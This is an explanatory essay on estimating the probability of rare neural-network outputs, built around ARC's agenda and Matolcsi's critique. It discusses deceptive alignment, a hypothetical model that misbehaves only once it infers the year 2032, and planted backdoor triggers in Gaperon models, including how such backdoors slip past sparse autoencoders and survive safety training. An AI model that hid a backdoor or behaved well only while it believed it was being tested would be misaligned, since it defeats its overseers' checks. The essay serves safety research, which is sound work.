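# Does estimating the probability of rare neural network outputs require modelling every mechanism in the network?

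## What does the argument say?

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a neural network will produce a specified output when that output is too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters. Training automatically adjusts them until the network's outputs score well on average over a set of examples. A network can score well on average and still produce very bad outputs on a few inputs, and people who work on AI safety want to know how rare those inputs are.

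Much of the published work on the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. David Matolcsi, who did theoretical research there from October 2023 to January 2025, has since published a detailed critique of its plans.

One objection to the work runs roughly as follows. The output is rare because the mechanism that produces it hardly ever runs. An estimator therefore has to find mechanisms that don't show up in the network's ordinary behaviour, and it can be sure of having found them all only by analysing the whole network. If that is right, estimating one small probability takes as much work as understanding the entire network.

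### The estimation problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem formally. A network M turns each input x into an output M(x). A distribution D gives each possible input a probability. A function C labels each output 1 if it is the rare event and 0 if it is not. The task is to estimate, efficiently,

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x ~ D.

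This p is the tail probability. For a chatbot, x would be a prompt and M(x) the reply. Wu and Hilton's experiments are much simpler. M predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) after a random string of tokens, and the event is that M ranks one particular token as the most likely. M is deterministic in this set-up, but a network that makes random choices also fits, since the random bits can count as part of the input.

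C can be elaborate. To formalise the event "M writes buggy code", Wu and Hilton suggest giving M's output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and counting the event as having occurred if the answer ends in "yes". When the rare output is a disaster, ARC calls C a catastrophe detector. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth, but not for a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. ARC's default design for C is a weaker but trusted AI system with extra time to examine each output. ARC assumes that developers could run this detector during training but not on everything M produces afterwards. If they could run it on everything, they could filter M's outputs and would have little need for an estimate. ARC admits that it does not know how to build a detector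 as good as the one it assumes. The objection concerns a different difficulty, which arises even if C is given.

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw inputs from D, run M and C on each, and count the catastrophes. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi supposes that the estimator has enough computing time for 10,000 such runs, which is its sampling budget. Suppose none of the 10,000 runs produces a catastrophe. If p were one in 100,000, the chance of this result would be 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. If p were one in a trillion, the chance would be 99.999999%. The result is only about 1.1 times as likely under the second value as under the first, so it hardly helps to distinguish them. Yet over a billion uses of the network, the first value means about 10,000 catastrophes, while the second means about one chance in a thousand of any catastrophe.

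The runs, none of which produced the event, show with 95% confidence that p is below roughly one in 3,300. More runs would lower this bound, but estimating a very small p still takes too many. The typical relative error of a count over n runs is about 1/√(pn), so measuring p to within 10% takes about 100/p runs, which is 100 billion runs for a one-in-a-billion event. Wu and Hilton point out that once p is well below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adopts their problem statement and also treats plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

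### Why anyone wants such small numbers

A failure absent from training can still matter, because a deployed system may handle far more inputs than it was trained on. The inputs can also change, as when users write "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training. An output that was one in a billion on the old inputs may be common on the new ones. A more worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while its inputs look like a test. ARC reasons that such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its tail probability would be higher than a harmless system's, even if both were tiny. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that small-sample benchmarks cannot measure low-probability misbehaviour directly, and it invites new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmarks.

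Matolcsi distinguishes two uses for the resulting estimate. The first is to treat it as the real probability of catastrophe in deployment. He is pessimistic about this use because that probability depends on facts about real-world inputs that the network may not contain. The second is to lower the estimate through training. An adversary searches for input distributions on which the estimate is high, and training then changes the network until it falls. The objection threatens both uses because an estimator that misses the mechanisms behind a catastrophe may give an estimate near zero. Readers could then be reassured by the estimate in the first case, and training would have nothing to reduce in the second.

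### The model that waits for 2032

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes a network that infers the current year on every input from clues such as the dates on newspaper articles. The network behaves exactly as its developers want if the inferred year is before 2032, but does something completely different if it is 2032.

A tester who sees only inputs and outputs has to write a prompt that makes the network compute the year as 2032. Changing the dates on the articles may not be enough, because other details will clash with the new dates, and a capable network can detect the mismatch and behave as usual. Hilton hopes that someone looking inside the network would see the branch itself and could cut it off.

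For low-probability estimation, the tester writes a distribution of prompts and doesn't need to find one that triggers the bad behaviour. She randomises the details she cannot guess, such as the name of the president in 2032, so that a tiny share of the draws would pass as genuine. She may never draw one of them. But suppose the estimator finds three neurons (single units of the network) that each check one detail, and finds that the bad behaviour follows if all three fire together. It can then detect that the catastrophe is possible on this distribution, and estimate its probability, without identifying what would make any of the three fire.

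The year check and the branch behind it form a mechanism, a part of the network's computation that turns a condition in the input or inside the network into an effect on the output. The branch is also a dedicated pathway, because it produces the rare output and has almost no effect on ordinary inputs. The year check is less clearly dedicated, since a network might well use the date for ordinary purposes too.

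A tester who knew where the branch was could examine only that branch. Otherwise, she might have to reverse engineer the whole network, which means working out what every part computes and how the parts together produce the network's behaviour. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* lists the "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks" among the earlier goals of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of networks.

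### The four steps

Set out in full, the objection has four steps.

1. Rare outputs often come from dedicated pathways.
2. An accurate estimate of the tail probability must account for every dedicated pathway that leads to the rare output.
3. An estimator cannot rule out a dedicated pathway in some part of the network without modelling that part.
4. Modelling every part of the network is reverse engineering it.

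If all four hold, anyone who can accurately estimate tail probabilities has already reverse engineered the network. The full argument is a reconstruction from remarks by ARC's researchers and Matolcsi, who were mostly making other points. Some of the ARC remarks come from people defending the research that the objection is aimed at.

Hilton's 2032 branch illustrates step 1. ARC gives a more abstract example, a "lethality" feature that would be informative about catastrophes but almost useless for modelling typical inputs. Both examples are invented, and they show that dedicated pathways are possible, not that trained networks contain many of them. Still, the objection only requires that rare outputs often depend on such pathways. A safety method has to work on dangerous networks, and one would expect a deceptively aligned network to contain mechanisms that ordinary inputs don't activate.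 It remains to be checked whether real networks produce their rare outputs this way, or through the same mechanisms that drive ordinary behaviour, pushed to extremes.

Step 2 is about completeness. Here an estimate is accurate if it has roughly the right order of magnitude, since the aim is to tell one in 100,000 from one in a trillion. Matolcsi considers the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random words from an English dictionary, gives a reply of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible, because there are "so many different unlikely ways" for the text to get there. These ways are turns a story can take, not parts of a network, so the example supports step 2 only by analogy. Hilton supports it more directly when he explains why ARC began with untrained networks, whose parameters are random. A trained network has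 a lot of structure, and for a mechanistic algorithm, one that deduces its estimate from the network's structure, "you actually have to find all that structure and exploit it". How much this matters depends on how wrong an estimate becomes when it leaves a mechanism out.

So far the objection requires only a list of the dedicated pathways. Step 3 extends the requirement to the whole network, on the ground that nobody can make the list without looking everywhere. Hilton's comments on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, support this step. He says it is not always possible to tell efficiently whether a network has a backdoor, and that an estimator may need advice that points it out. Matolcsi describes a related difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Under the ARC plan he knew, an automated search would build an explanation of the network bit by bit,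 in the hope of covering everything that could hide deception before its limited computing budget ran out. Someone has to decide what the search should work on, a problem known as capacity allocation, and he saw no solution to it.

Neither remark establishes step 3. A backdoor that is hard to find without advice may still be easy to handle with advice, and the advice need not describe the rest of the network. Capacity allocation may be solvable even if it is still unsolved. Step 3 therefore looks like the easiest of the four steps to challenge, and there are three ways to do so. An estimator might detect rare outputs without analysing mechanisms, by searching for the inputs that trigger them. It might analyse a mechanism but leave much about it unknown. Or it might work backwards from the rare output and analyse only the mechanisms that lead there.

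Step 4 looks true by definition, and ARC's own language seems to support it. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC says it aims for "full, algorithmic understanding" of networks. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to ARC describes the explanations ARC now wants as "an exhaustive account of a model's learned structure", and grants that this makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious. But such an account may not be the same thing as reverse engineering, because ARC's explanations are formal objects for an algorithm to read, and no human needs to understand them.

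ARC holds that if a mechanistic estimator does worse than random sampling, the explanation it used cannot have been a full one. Equivalently, a full explanation is sufficient for an estimate at least as good as sampling. The objection holds only if a full explanation is also necessary for such an estimate, which does not follow from ARC's claim.

### What hangs on it

The objection matters in practice because it bears on whether low-probability estimation is easier than understanding the network. Wu and Hilton call estimation a "more modest goal" than preventing bad outputs altogether, but that comparison doesn't show that it is easier than understanding the network. If the objection holds, nobody should expect reliable estimates for a large network until someone has reverse engineered it. That looks a long way off, since the subtitle of ARC's *AlgZoo* is "uninterpreted models with fewer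 than 1,500 parameters" and large language models have billions or more.

If correct, the objection would also change the value of partial progress. Hilton recommends low-probability estimation to interpretability researchers as a test of whether their methods are useful for safety, with an explanation judged by how much it improves the estimates. This test works best if a partial explanation makes the estimate somewhat better. If missing a single pathway can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude, an explanation of nine tenths of the network might score no better than none. ARC measures understanding and estimation separately. *AlgZoo* measures "full understanding" by how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation, and it has a second measure that compares an estimate's error with the computing time spent on it. ARC considers the second more relevant to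 low-probability estimation. A method could in principle do well on the second measure while falling short on the first, but the objection is in effect that this will not happen for rare outputs.

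## Are rare outputs produced by mechanisms that ordinary behaviour does not use?

Step 1 of the objection is that rare outputs often come from dedicated pathways, but an output's low probability is not in itself evidence of such a pathway. A network can produce an output once in a hundred million runs even if all its parts are also used in other runs.

### Three origins of a rare output

A rare output can come from a dedicated pathway, such as the 2032 branch in Hilton's talk *Low Probability Estimation*. An observer would learn almost nothing about that branch from ten thousand ordinary runs.

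A rare output can also come from ordinary features that happen to be active together. A feature is a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that goes with some property of the input. ARC imagines a catastrophe detector that converts each action into a list of numbers and flags the action only if that list is too large in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose that for each direction the network has one feature that pushes the list in that direction, and that each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)^20 = 10^-40, which is too rare to observe by sampling. But each feature is active about 100 times in 10,000 runs, so an estimator can learn what each one does from ordinary behaviour.

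The last way a rare output can arise is through an extreme value of a sum. A language model scores each possible next token by adding up many contributions, then outputs the token with the highest total. Extreme totals can be very rare even when each contribution is ordinary. For example, 1,000 fair coin tosses usually give about 500 heads, and the chance of 589 or more is about 10^-8, although the coins behave the same way in both cases. An output that depends on such a total can likewise come from the same mechanisms as ordinary outputs.

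Only the dedicated pathway supports step 1 as stated. When a rare output comes from a coincidence or an extreme value, every mechanism behind it also operates on ordinary inputs, so the estimator doesn't have to search parts of the network that those inputs don't use. It still has to extrapolate, and it may go wrong if the 20 features are not independent or if the sum reaches high values more often than its typical behaviour suggests.

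A rare output can involve both a coincidence and a dedicated mechanism. Hilton's three neurons may each fire fairly often, so that their firing together is a coincidence, while the branch they trigger is dedicated. An apparent coincidence can also be caused by a dedicated pathway. If some mechanism runs on one input in 10^8 and always activates all 20 of ARC's features when it runs, the probability that all 20 are active is at least 10^-8, and practically all of that probability comes from the one mechanism.

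### What average-case losses leave out

Deducing a tail probability from a network's structure requires a description of its activations. Interpretability researchers often get one from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that approximates each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Training adjusts the list until the approximations are close to the original activations, on average, over a large sample of inputs.

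ARC points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the sample used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is unlikely to contain any, so the SAE may never learn the features that matter for them. Researchers have trained SAEs on samples of 4 billion tokens and of 50 million. An event that occurs at one token in 10^8 would appear about 40 times in the larger sample and probably not at all in the smaller one.

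Even 40 instances provide little training signal. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) explain why mathematically in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Ordinary training changes each feature in proportion to how much the change affects the average loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A feature that is active with probability ρ affects only that fraction of the inputs, so averaging multiplies its training signal by ρ. Training therefore corrects the same error more slowly in a rarer feature.

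In their analysis, plain gradient descent takes at least ρ_max/ρ_min times as long to correct the slowest-learning combination of features as the fastest, where ρ_max and ρ_min are the highest and lowest feature frequencies. If there are 16,384 features and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, that ratio is 16,384. For Adam, the training algorithm used for many SAEs, their lower bound under simplifying assumptions is the square root of the ratio, which is 128 here.

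Vafaii and colleagues also propose a partial fix, which rescales the updates to cancel the factor ρ. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, their method detected the rarest quarter of the features better than every other method they tested. But rescaling can't help with a feature that never occurs in the sample, because its training signal is zero.

SAEs trained on photographs of birds show the same weakness. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few of the photographs contained, and attributes this to too little training signal. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether repeated SAE training runs find the same features, likewise reports a correlation between how often a feature occurs and how reproducibly SAEs learn it.

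ARC has proposed a modified SAE that doesn't rely on a sample. It starts from an assumed distribution of activations at one layer (one stage of the network's computation) and calculates a bound on the loss at the next layer analytically. In principle, such a calculation can respond to events that no sample would contain. But the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a model Q fits a true distribution P:

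KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence is still an average, weighting each outcome x by its true probability. ARC's "lethality" feature would hardly improve the model's fit on typical inputs, so minimising the KL divergence would do little to make the model learn it.

A calculation shows how little. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 10^-8 and that the fitted model gives it e^-50, or about 2 × 10^-22. The error adds about

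10^-8 × ln(10^-8 / e^-50) = 10^-8 × (50 − 18.4) ≈ 3 × 10^-7 nats

to the KL divergence (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A model that treats a feature as active on 50.04% of inputs, when the true figure is 50%, pays about the same. Yet its estimate of the tail probability is too low by a factor of about 5 × 10^13. In a billion runs the event would occur about ten times, while the model's expected count is 2 × 10^-13. A model with room for a limited number of features will usually reduce its loss more by refining common ones than by adding the feature on which the whole tail depends. ARC considers the choice of a loss that is more sensitive to tails a major open question.

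This shows that the usual ways of describing a network are likely to leave out any pathways dedicated to rare outputs, but not that such pathways exist.

### Inside models with planted backdoors

The most direct evidence on dedicated pathways comes from models in which developers have planted backdoors. Because researchers know the trigger, they can compare the network's activations with and without it. A group at Inria has published three such studies of Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models. Gaperon's developers put two harmless triggers, each a short Latin phrase, into its training data. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other makes it switch from English to German. The French trigger works about 99% of the time in the model with 8 billion parameters.

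In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers use their own mechanisms. They studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Using activation patching, they ran the model on text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's activations with those typical of the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then used patching on text without triggers to find the heads that normally carry the output language, and compared the ten heads with the strongest effects in each case.

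In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. This gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all distinct heads) of 0.18 to 0.43, whereas chance would give an index below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over components the model already uses for language. A wholly separate pathway would have shown almost no overlap. But four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads, and the overlap reveals little about how the model recognises the trigger.

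Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Early attention heads gather information about the trigger into the last position of the text. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the heads' contributions fell to almost zero when the researchers scrambled the trigger's tokens. The signal then crosses the middle layers, where a probe (a simple classifier trained to tell French from English activations) labels it as English. In the last layer, a block that processes each position separately turns the signal into French and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

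Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual representation of French. That geometric claim is weak, because they found no stable direction for French in many of those layers. The causal evidence is better, because corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, even where the probe detected only English.

The backdoor therefore uses a dedicated mechanism to recognise the trigger and a shared one to produce French. The components that recognise the trigger may also be used in ordinary behaviour. Patching measured only what the early heads contribute to the language switch, and corrupting the last position also damaged the model's general abilities. The dormant part may be a particular pattern of activity across components that also have other functions.

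In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) came close to testing ARC's worry about SAEs. They trained SAEs on the activations of two Gaperon models, using training data in which about 1%, about 0.02% or none of the text was triggered. They scored how well each feature's activity identified triggered prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also tested whether removing features stopped the language switch and whether adding one caused it.

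Reducing the share of triggered text from 1% to 0.02% lowered the best French detector's score from 0.96 to 0.30 in layer 26 of the larger model, but only from 1.00 to 0.95 in layer 15. Antoun and colleagues also found that some features identified the trigger perfectly, yet removing them had almost no effect on the output.

The SAEs trained on data without triggers still learned useful language features. Adding one of these features in layer 15 made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time, and adding another made it continue them in German 93% of the time. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's layer-15 activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, triggered prompts led to French only 16% of the time and never to German. The SAEs had kept features for writing French and German but lost most of the signal from the trigger, as we would expect from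 ARC's reasoning.

This evidence is mixed. Antoun and colleagues also had to exclude results from some SAEs trained with triggers because they failed the same check, and in layer 26 some trigger-free SAEs preserved the switch in 75% of French cases and 92% of German ones. Still, the conditions were easier than in ARC's problem, since even the 0.02% share, or one in 5,000, is 20,000 times as frequent as an event with probability 10^-8.

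A pathway that has no effect on ordinary outputs may still affect the activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model with a planted backdoor. The strings it ranked first resembled the trigger, although none of them activated the backdoor. On a second model, it identified a theme related to the trigger, again without activating the backdoor. An estimator might therefore find a dedicated pathway from inputs that are similar to its trigger.

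*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a different reason to think that rare pathways may be detectable. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns features across several layers or models together. The paper's crosscoder was trained on a small backdoored model, using text that did not contain the backdoor trigger. Its features still interacted much more strongly than usual when the model processed the trigger. This would help someone monitoring a model in use, but it is less useful for estimating the probability of a rare output before anyone has seen an input that triggers it.

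### From planted backdoors to ordinary training

Planted backdoors show that training can build a dedicated mechanism for recognising a rare condition if the training data reward it. These backdoors can also survive safety training, as they did in work by Hubinger and colleagues cited in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). This would be expected if the safety training used inputs that didn't activate the backdoors, since training on such inputs would do little to change them.

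We can't tell from backdoored models how often training builds such mechanisms when nobody plants them. The developers of a backdoored model make sure that its training includes enough triggered examples, and the backdoor may not work with too few. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, a family of models whose training data included 50 triggered conversations, repeated twice. The trigger did not work reliably in early tests, and they suggest that there were too few examples.

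The arithmetic that makes an SAE slow to learn rare features also applies to the network's own training. A mechanism that helps on one training input in 10^8 gets only a 10^-8 share of the average training signal. Ordinary training therefore puts little pressure on the network to build a mechanism solely for an output that hardly ever appeared in the data.

Training may produce a dedicated pathway for an output that is rare on D, the distribution over which we estimate its probability, if that output was common in training. For example, a model's machinery for writing French is used often in training, even if D consists of English prompts that almost never lead to French. Whether a pathway counts as dedicated therefore depends on D as well as on the network.

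Training may also produce specialised mechanisms for individual items that recur in the data. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found signs of this in OLMo-2 7B, a language model in which they had planted no trigger. They split the model's weights into components and ordered them by curvature, which measures how sharply the average loss rises when a component changes. Changing a low-curvature component has little effect on the average loss, but it may greatly affect the loss on a few inputs.

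Removing the low-curvature components suppressed the model's recitation of memorised training text. It also hurt arithmetic and recall of facts, but largely spared logical reasoning. Merullo and colleagues infer that arithmetic and factual recall rely on narrowly used directions in the weights. However, the low-curvature components also respond to text the model hasn't memorised. In one layer, the lower half of the components responded only 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. These results support the idea that ordinary training creates specialised mechanisms, but the specialisation is partial, and these mechanisms serve text and tasks that occurred in training.

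### Accidental and deliberate failures

The available evidence suggests that ordinary mechanisms cause accidental failures, meaning those that no part of the network is directed towards producing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* tested small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tokens with probabilities from 10^-9 to 10^-5. Its new estimator fits a smooth distribution to ordinary final-layer activations, then moves gradually towards the region where the target token scores highest. It often outperformed the older activation-based method when the scoring penalised over- and underestimates about equally. This suggests that many of these tokens score highest because ordinary activations take extreme values, but the estimator uses only the final layer, so its results don't show what produced those values.

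Harmful replies from larger models may also be close to ordinary behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that shifts the model's activations to make such replies more common, then corrects the estimate for the shift. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of around 10^-4 for a given query, whereas plain sampling would produce 0.05 harmful replies on average. If a modest shift is enough to produce these replies, the model probably already has the mechanisms for them but normally gives higher probability to other replies.

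*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also suggests that rare outputs come from mechanisms that ordinary behaviour uses. The researchers estimated the probability of severe responses through a series of levels of increasing severity, and tested the method on ten models whose parameters are public. The estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever they ran both. The method works best when milder responses lead towards worse ones, and a branch of the network that switches on all at once would provide no such intermediate steps. But the researchers claim accuracy only over the range that direct sampling could check, and a branch that fires once in a trillion runs would lie far outside it.

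Deliberate failures are different. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that a system cannot take them by accident, whereas a deceptively aligned system would sometimes choose to take them. As the 20-feature example illustrates, if an elaborate harmful action has a probability of 10^-9 rather than 10^-40, something in the network is probably coordinating its parts. ARC therefore thinks an estimator could distinguish deceptive systems from harmless ones without accurately estimating the probability of accidental catastrophes. It would only need to detect that the network might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions.

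Even a deliberate failure need not have a separate pathway from start to finish. A deceptive system would presumably use its ordinary abilities to plan and write, much as Gaperon's triggers work through its ordinary language mechanisms. The check for an opportunity might also run on every input, as Hilton's year check does, but almost never come out positive. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way.

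Nobody has counted the dedicated pathways in a network trained without planted triggers, so the "often" in step 1 is not based on measurement. Step 1 looks mostly wrong for accidental failures. For backdoors and deliberate failures, a weaker version is plausible, in which ordinary inputs leave at least one necessary link unused but regularly use the rest of the route. This version is enough to support the objection, because an estimator that models everything except that link may still give no indication that the output is possible.

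## How wrong is an estimate that leaves a mechanism out?

Step 2 of the objection is that an accurate estimate must account for every dedicated pathway. Whether this is true depends on how much each pathway contributes to the tail probability.

### The omitted share

Suppose that every input leading to the rare output does so through exactly one pathway. The tail probability is then a sum,

p = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n,

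where p_i is the probability of drawing an input that produces the output through pathway i. An estimator that gets some of these terms right and leaves out the rest will return p × (1 − s), where s is the omitted pathways' share of the total. If an estimate only has to be within a factor of ten, s can be as large as 90%.

In a network with a tail probability of 10^-8, one pathway might contribute 6 × 10^-9, another 3 × 10^-9, and 1,000 others 10^-12 each. This tail is concentrated in the two largest pathways, so an estimator that models only those two returns 9 × 10^-9, which is 10% too low, even though it ignores the other 1,000.

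If a network has the same tail probability but spreads it evenly over 10,000 pathways, each pathway contributes 10^-12. An estimator that models ten of them returns 10^-11, which is a thousand times too low. It would have to model 1,000 pathways to come within a factor of ten.

Many tails could lie between these extremes. If the i-th largest of 10,000 pathways contributes in proportion to 1/i, the ten largest make up about 30% of the total, and modelling them alone gives the right order of magnitude. Step 2 is therefore wrong for concentrated tails and nearly right for evenly spread ones. The accuracy of an estimate depends more on the modelled pathways' share of the total than on their number. In the concentrated network, an estimator that modelled all 1,000 small pathways but missed the two large ones would return 10^-9, which is ten times too low.

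If some inputs trigger several pathways at once, leaving one out causes a smaller error, because the modelled pathways already cover some of the same inputs. An omission can also make an estimate too high. If a refusal mechanism blocks 999 out of 1,000 harmful replies, an estimator that leaves it out will overestimate a thousandfold. An estimator will also overestimate if it leaves out conditions that the output requires. In ARC's example, an estimator that included only ten of the 20 features would get 10^-20 instead of 10^-40.

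The two directions of error need not count equally. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of p to q. An estimate that is 10% too low scores about 0.006, and one that is a thousand times too low scores about 992. One that is a thousand times too high scores only 5.9.

Nobody has measured how a real network's tail probability divides among its mechanisms, but there is some evidence on how it divides among prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compares harmful requests with 25 ordinary rewordings of each. For the model Phi-4, one request had an estimated 5 × 10^-12 chance of a harmful reply, while its most dangerous rewording had a chance of 1.5 × 10^-3. If users chose equally often among the 26 wordings, the average would be at least 6 × 10^-5, and an estimate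 based on the original wording alone would be more than ten million times too low. This doesn't show that the probability is spread across several mechanisms, because all 26 wordings may work through the same one, with some activating it more strongly.

### Ten random words

Matolcsi's example of a chatbot that gets ten random words and ends a long reply with a threat looks like an extreme case of a spread tail. A dictionary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 such prompts, each with a probability of about 10^-47, so no single prompt can contribute more than that to the tail probability. If the tail probability were 10^-12, at least 10^35 prompts would have to contribute to it, and most of them could presumably lead to the threat through many stories, which makes too many routes to list one by one.

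An estimator may not have to model every mechanism. Any given word appears in about one prompt in 5,000, and so in roughly 10^43 different prompts. If a few hundred violent words account for most of the threats, and they all act through the same mechanism for writing a villain's lines, then a huge number of texts produce the tail through only a few mechanisms. We don't know whether ChatGPT is like this, and we can't determine it from the number of texts alone.

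In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated a tail of this kind without tracing any of the routes. They measured how often a small model trained on children's stories would continue one opening line with 100 tokens that were very hard to read, according to a readability index based on word and sentence length. Their method repeatedly rewrites the end of a text, favours rewrites with unusual scores, and then corrects for that bias. With about 400 million generated tokens, it reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could detect with a similar number.

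The hardest texts to read were often highly repetitive, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. Many different texts thus shared one kind of behaviour, which is a hopeful sign that a tail spread over texts can be managed. But the estimates are rough. Doubling the length of the simulation changed some of the estimates furthest into the tail by almost their full size, and Dorman and colleagues claim only that these are probably of the right order of magnitude.

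The probability of Matolcsi's threat is harder to estimate than that of poor readability. A readability score can rise gradually, which can guide a search, but a reply either ends with "I want to kill you" or doesn't. Dorman and colleagues say that a property that is zero for nearly every text needs a smoothly varying substitute that correlates well with it. One candidate is the probability the model assigns to the threat as its next words. A search guided by such a substitute could still miss a whole family of stories. The example therefore shows that an estimator must account for many routes to the threat together, which is a weaker conclusion than Matolcsi's view that a reliable estimate is impossible.

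### Bounding what was left out

These calculations assume that we know every pathway, but someone making an estimate doesn't. In the spread network, they find ten pathways of 10^-12 each and can't tell from those that another 9,990 exist. In the concentrated network, they can't tell from the two large pathways that the rest add only 10^-9. A defender of the objection can therefore replace step 2 with the requirement that the person making the estimate must know that whatever they omitted is small. Step 3 would then imply that they can know this only by modelling everything.

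Modelling a mechanism means working out when it runs and what it does, well enough to estimate its contribution. An estimator can instead bound the mechanism by showing that its contribution cannot exceed some figure, which may take much less knowledge. For example, ten thousand runs without the rare output bound the combined contribution of all the pathways without any look inside the network, but that bound, about one in 3,300, is far too high.

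If every omitted pathway depends on the same condition, their total contribution cannot exceed the probability of that condition, however many pathways there are. Suppose that an AI system can move money only by calling one payment tool, and that it calls the tool on one input in 100,000. All the pathways to a fraudulent payment, known and unknown, then have a total probability of at most 1 in 100,000. The developers don't need to analyse the network to know that every pathway goes through the tool, because they built the system that way.

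Suppose they can also generate inputs that lead to a call, in the same proportions as they occur under D. If 10,000 of these inputs produce no fraud, then with 95% confidence the chance of fraud given a call is below about 3 × 10^-4, and the overall probability of fraud is below 3 × 10^-9. A billion runs on ordinary inputs with no fraud would give the same bound. In the concentrated network, a bound of this size on the omitted pathways would put the tail probability between 9 × 10^-9 and 1.2 × 10^-8, without anyone modelling the 1,000 small pathways.

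Such a bound is useless if the shared condition is too common. Every route to Matolcsi's threat requires a reply of at least 100 words, but if half of all replies are that long, the bound on the threat's probability is one half.

Requiring several conditions to hold at once may not lower the guaranteed upper bound. In ARC's example, each of 20 features is active with probability 1/100, and the bound on all 20 being active together is also 1/100, because they might always be active at the same time. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 10^-40, which is 38 orders of magnitude lower. That assumption may be a reasonable default, but it does not guarantee that the true probability is this low.

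Wu and Hilton's language-model experiments provide another example. Every pathway to the target token must close the gap between that token's score and the highest score. Suppose this gap is on average six standard deviations wide. If it follows a normal distribution, the token has the highest score with a probability of about 10^-9. Wu and Hilton's simplest method fitted a version of this assumption and did barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation and holds for any distribution. Here the bound is 1/(1 + 6²), or one in 37. It can't be lower, because a pathway that closes the gap on one input in 37 is consistent with the same mean and standard deviation.

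Bounds on separate pathways also add up. If an estimator can only bound the contribution of each of 10,000 pathways at 10^-9, its bound on the total is 10^-5.

It is also hard to know that every pathway depends on the condition. Developers made the payment tool a bottleneck, but nobody designs the bottlenecks inside a trained network. In Hilton's example, the year check bounds the harm from the 2032 branch, but another branch might cause harm without using the year. Ruling that out requires examining the parts of the network that could contain such a branch, which supports step 3. Step 3 therefore fails when we know in advance that every pathway depends on a rare condition, but otherwise it remains plausible as a claim about guarantees.

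However, the objection can't reasonably require an accurate estimate or a tight bound for every possible network, because reverse engineering wouldn't provide one either. ARC acknowledges that accurately estimating such probabilities for arbitrary programs is at least NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Its example is an AI system that acts catastrophically whenever its input solves a particular logic puzzle. Someone could read every clause of the puzzle and see exactly how the system uses it, yet still be unable to work out how many solutions there are.

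### Detecting an excess

ARC responds to worries about accuracy by arguing that its estimates "do not need to be perfectly accurate to detect deceptive systems", because deliberate catastrophes would be far more common than accidental ones.

Suppose the benign model's tail probability is 10^-40 and the deceptive model's is 10^-9. An estimator that misses 99.9% of the deceptive model's probability returns 10^-12, which is still 10^28 times the benign figure. The same thousandfold error made the estimate for the spread network badly wrong, but here it does no harm, because the estimator only has to account for enough pathways to show that the deceptive model's probability is higher than the benign model's.

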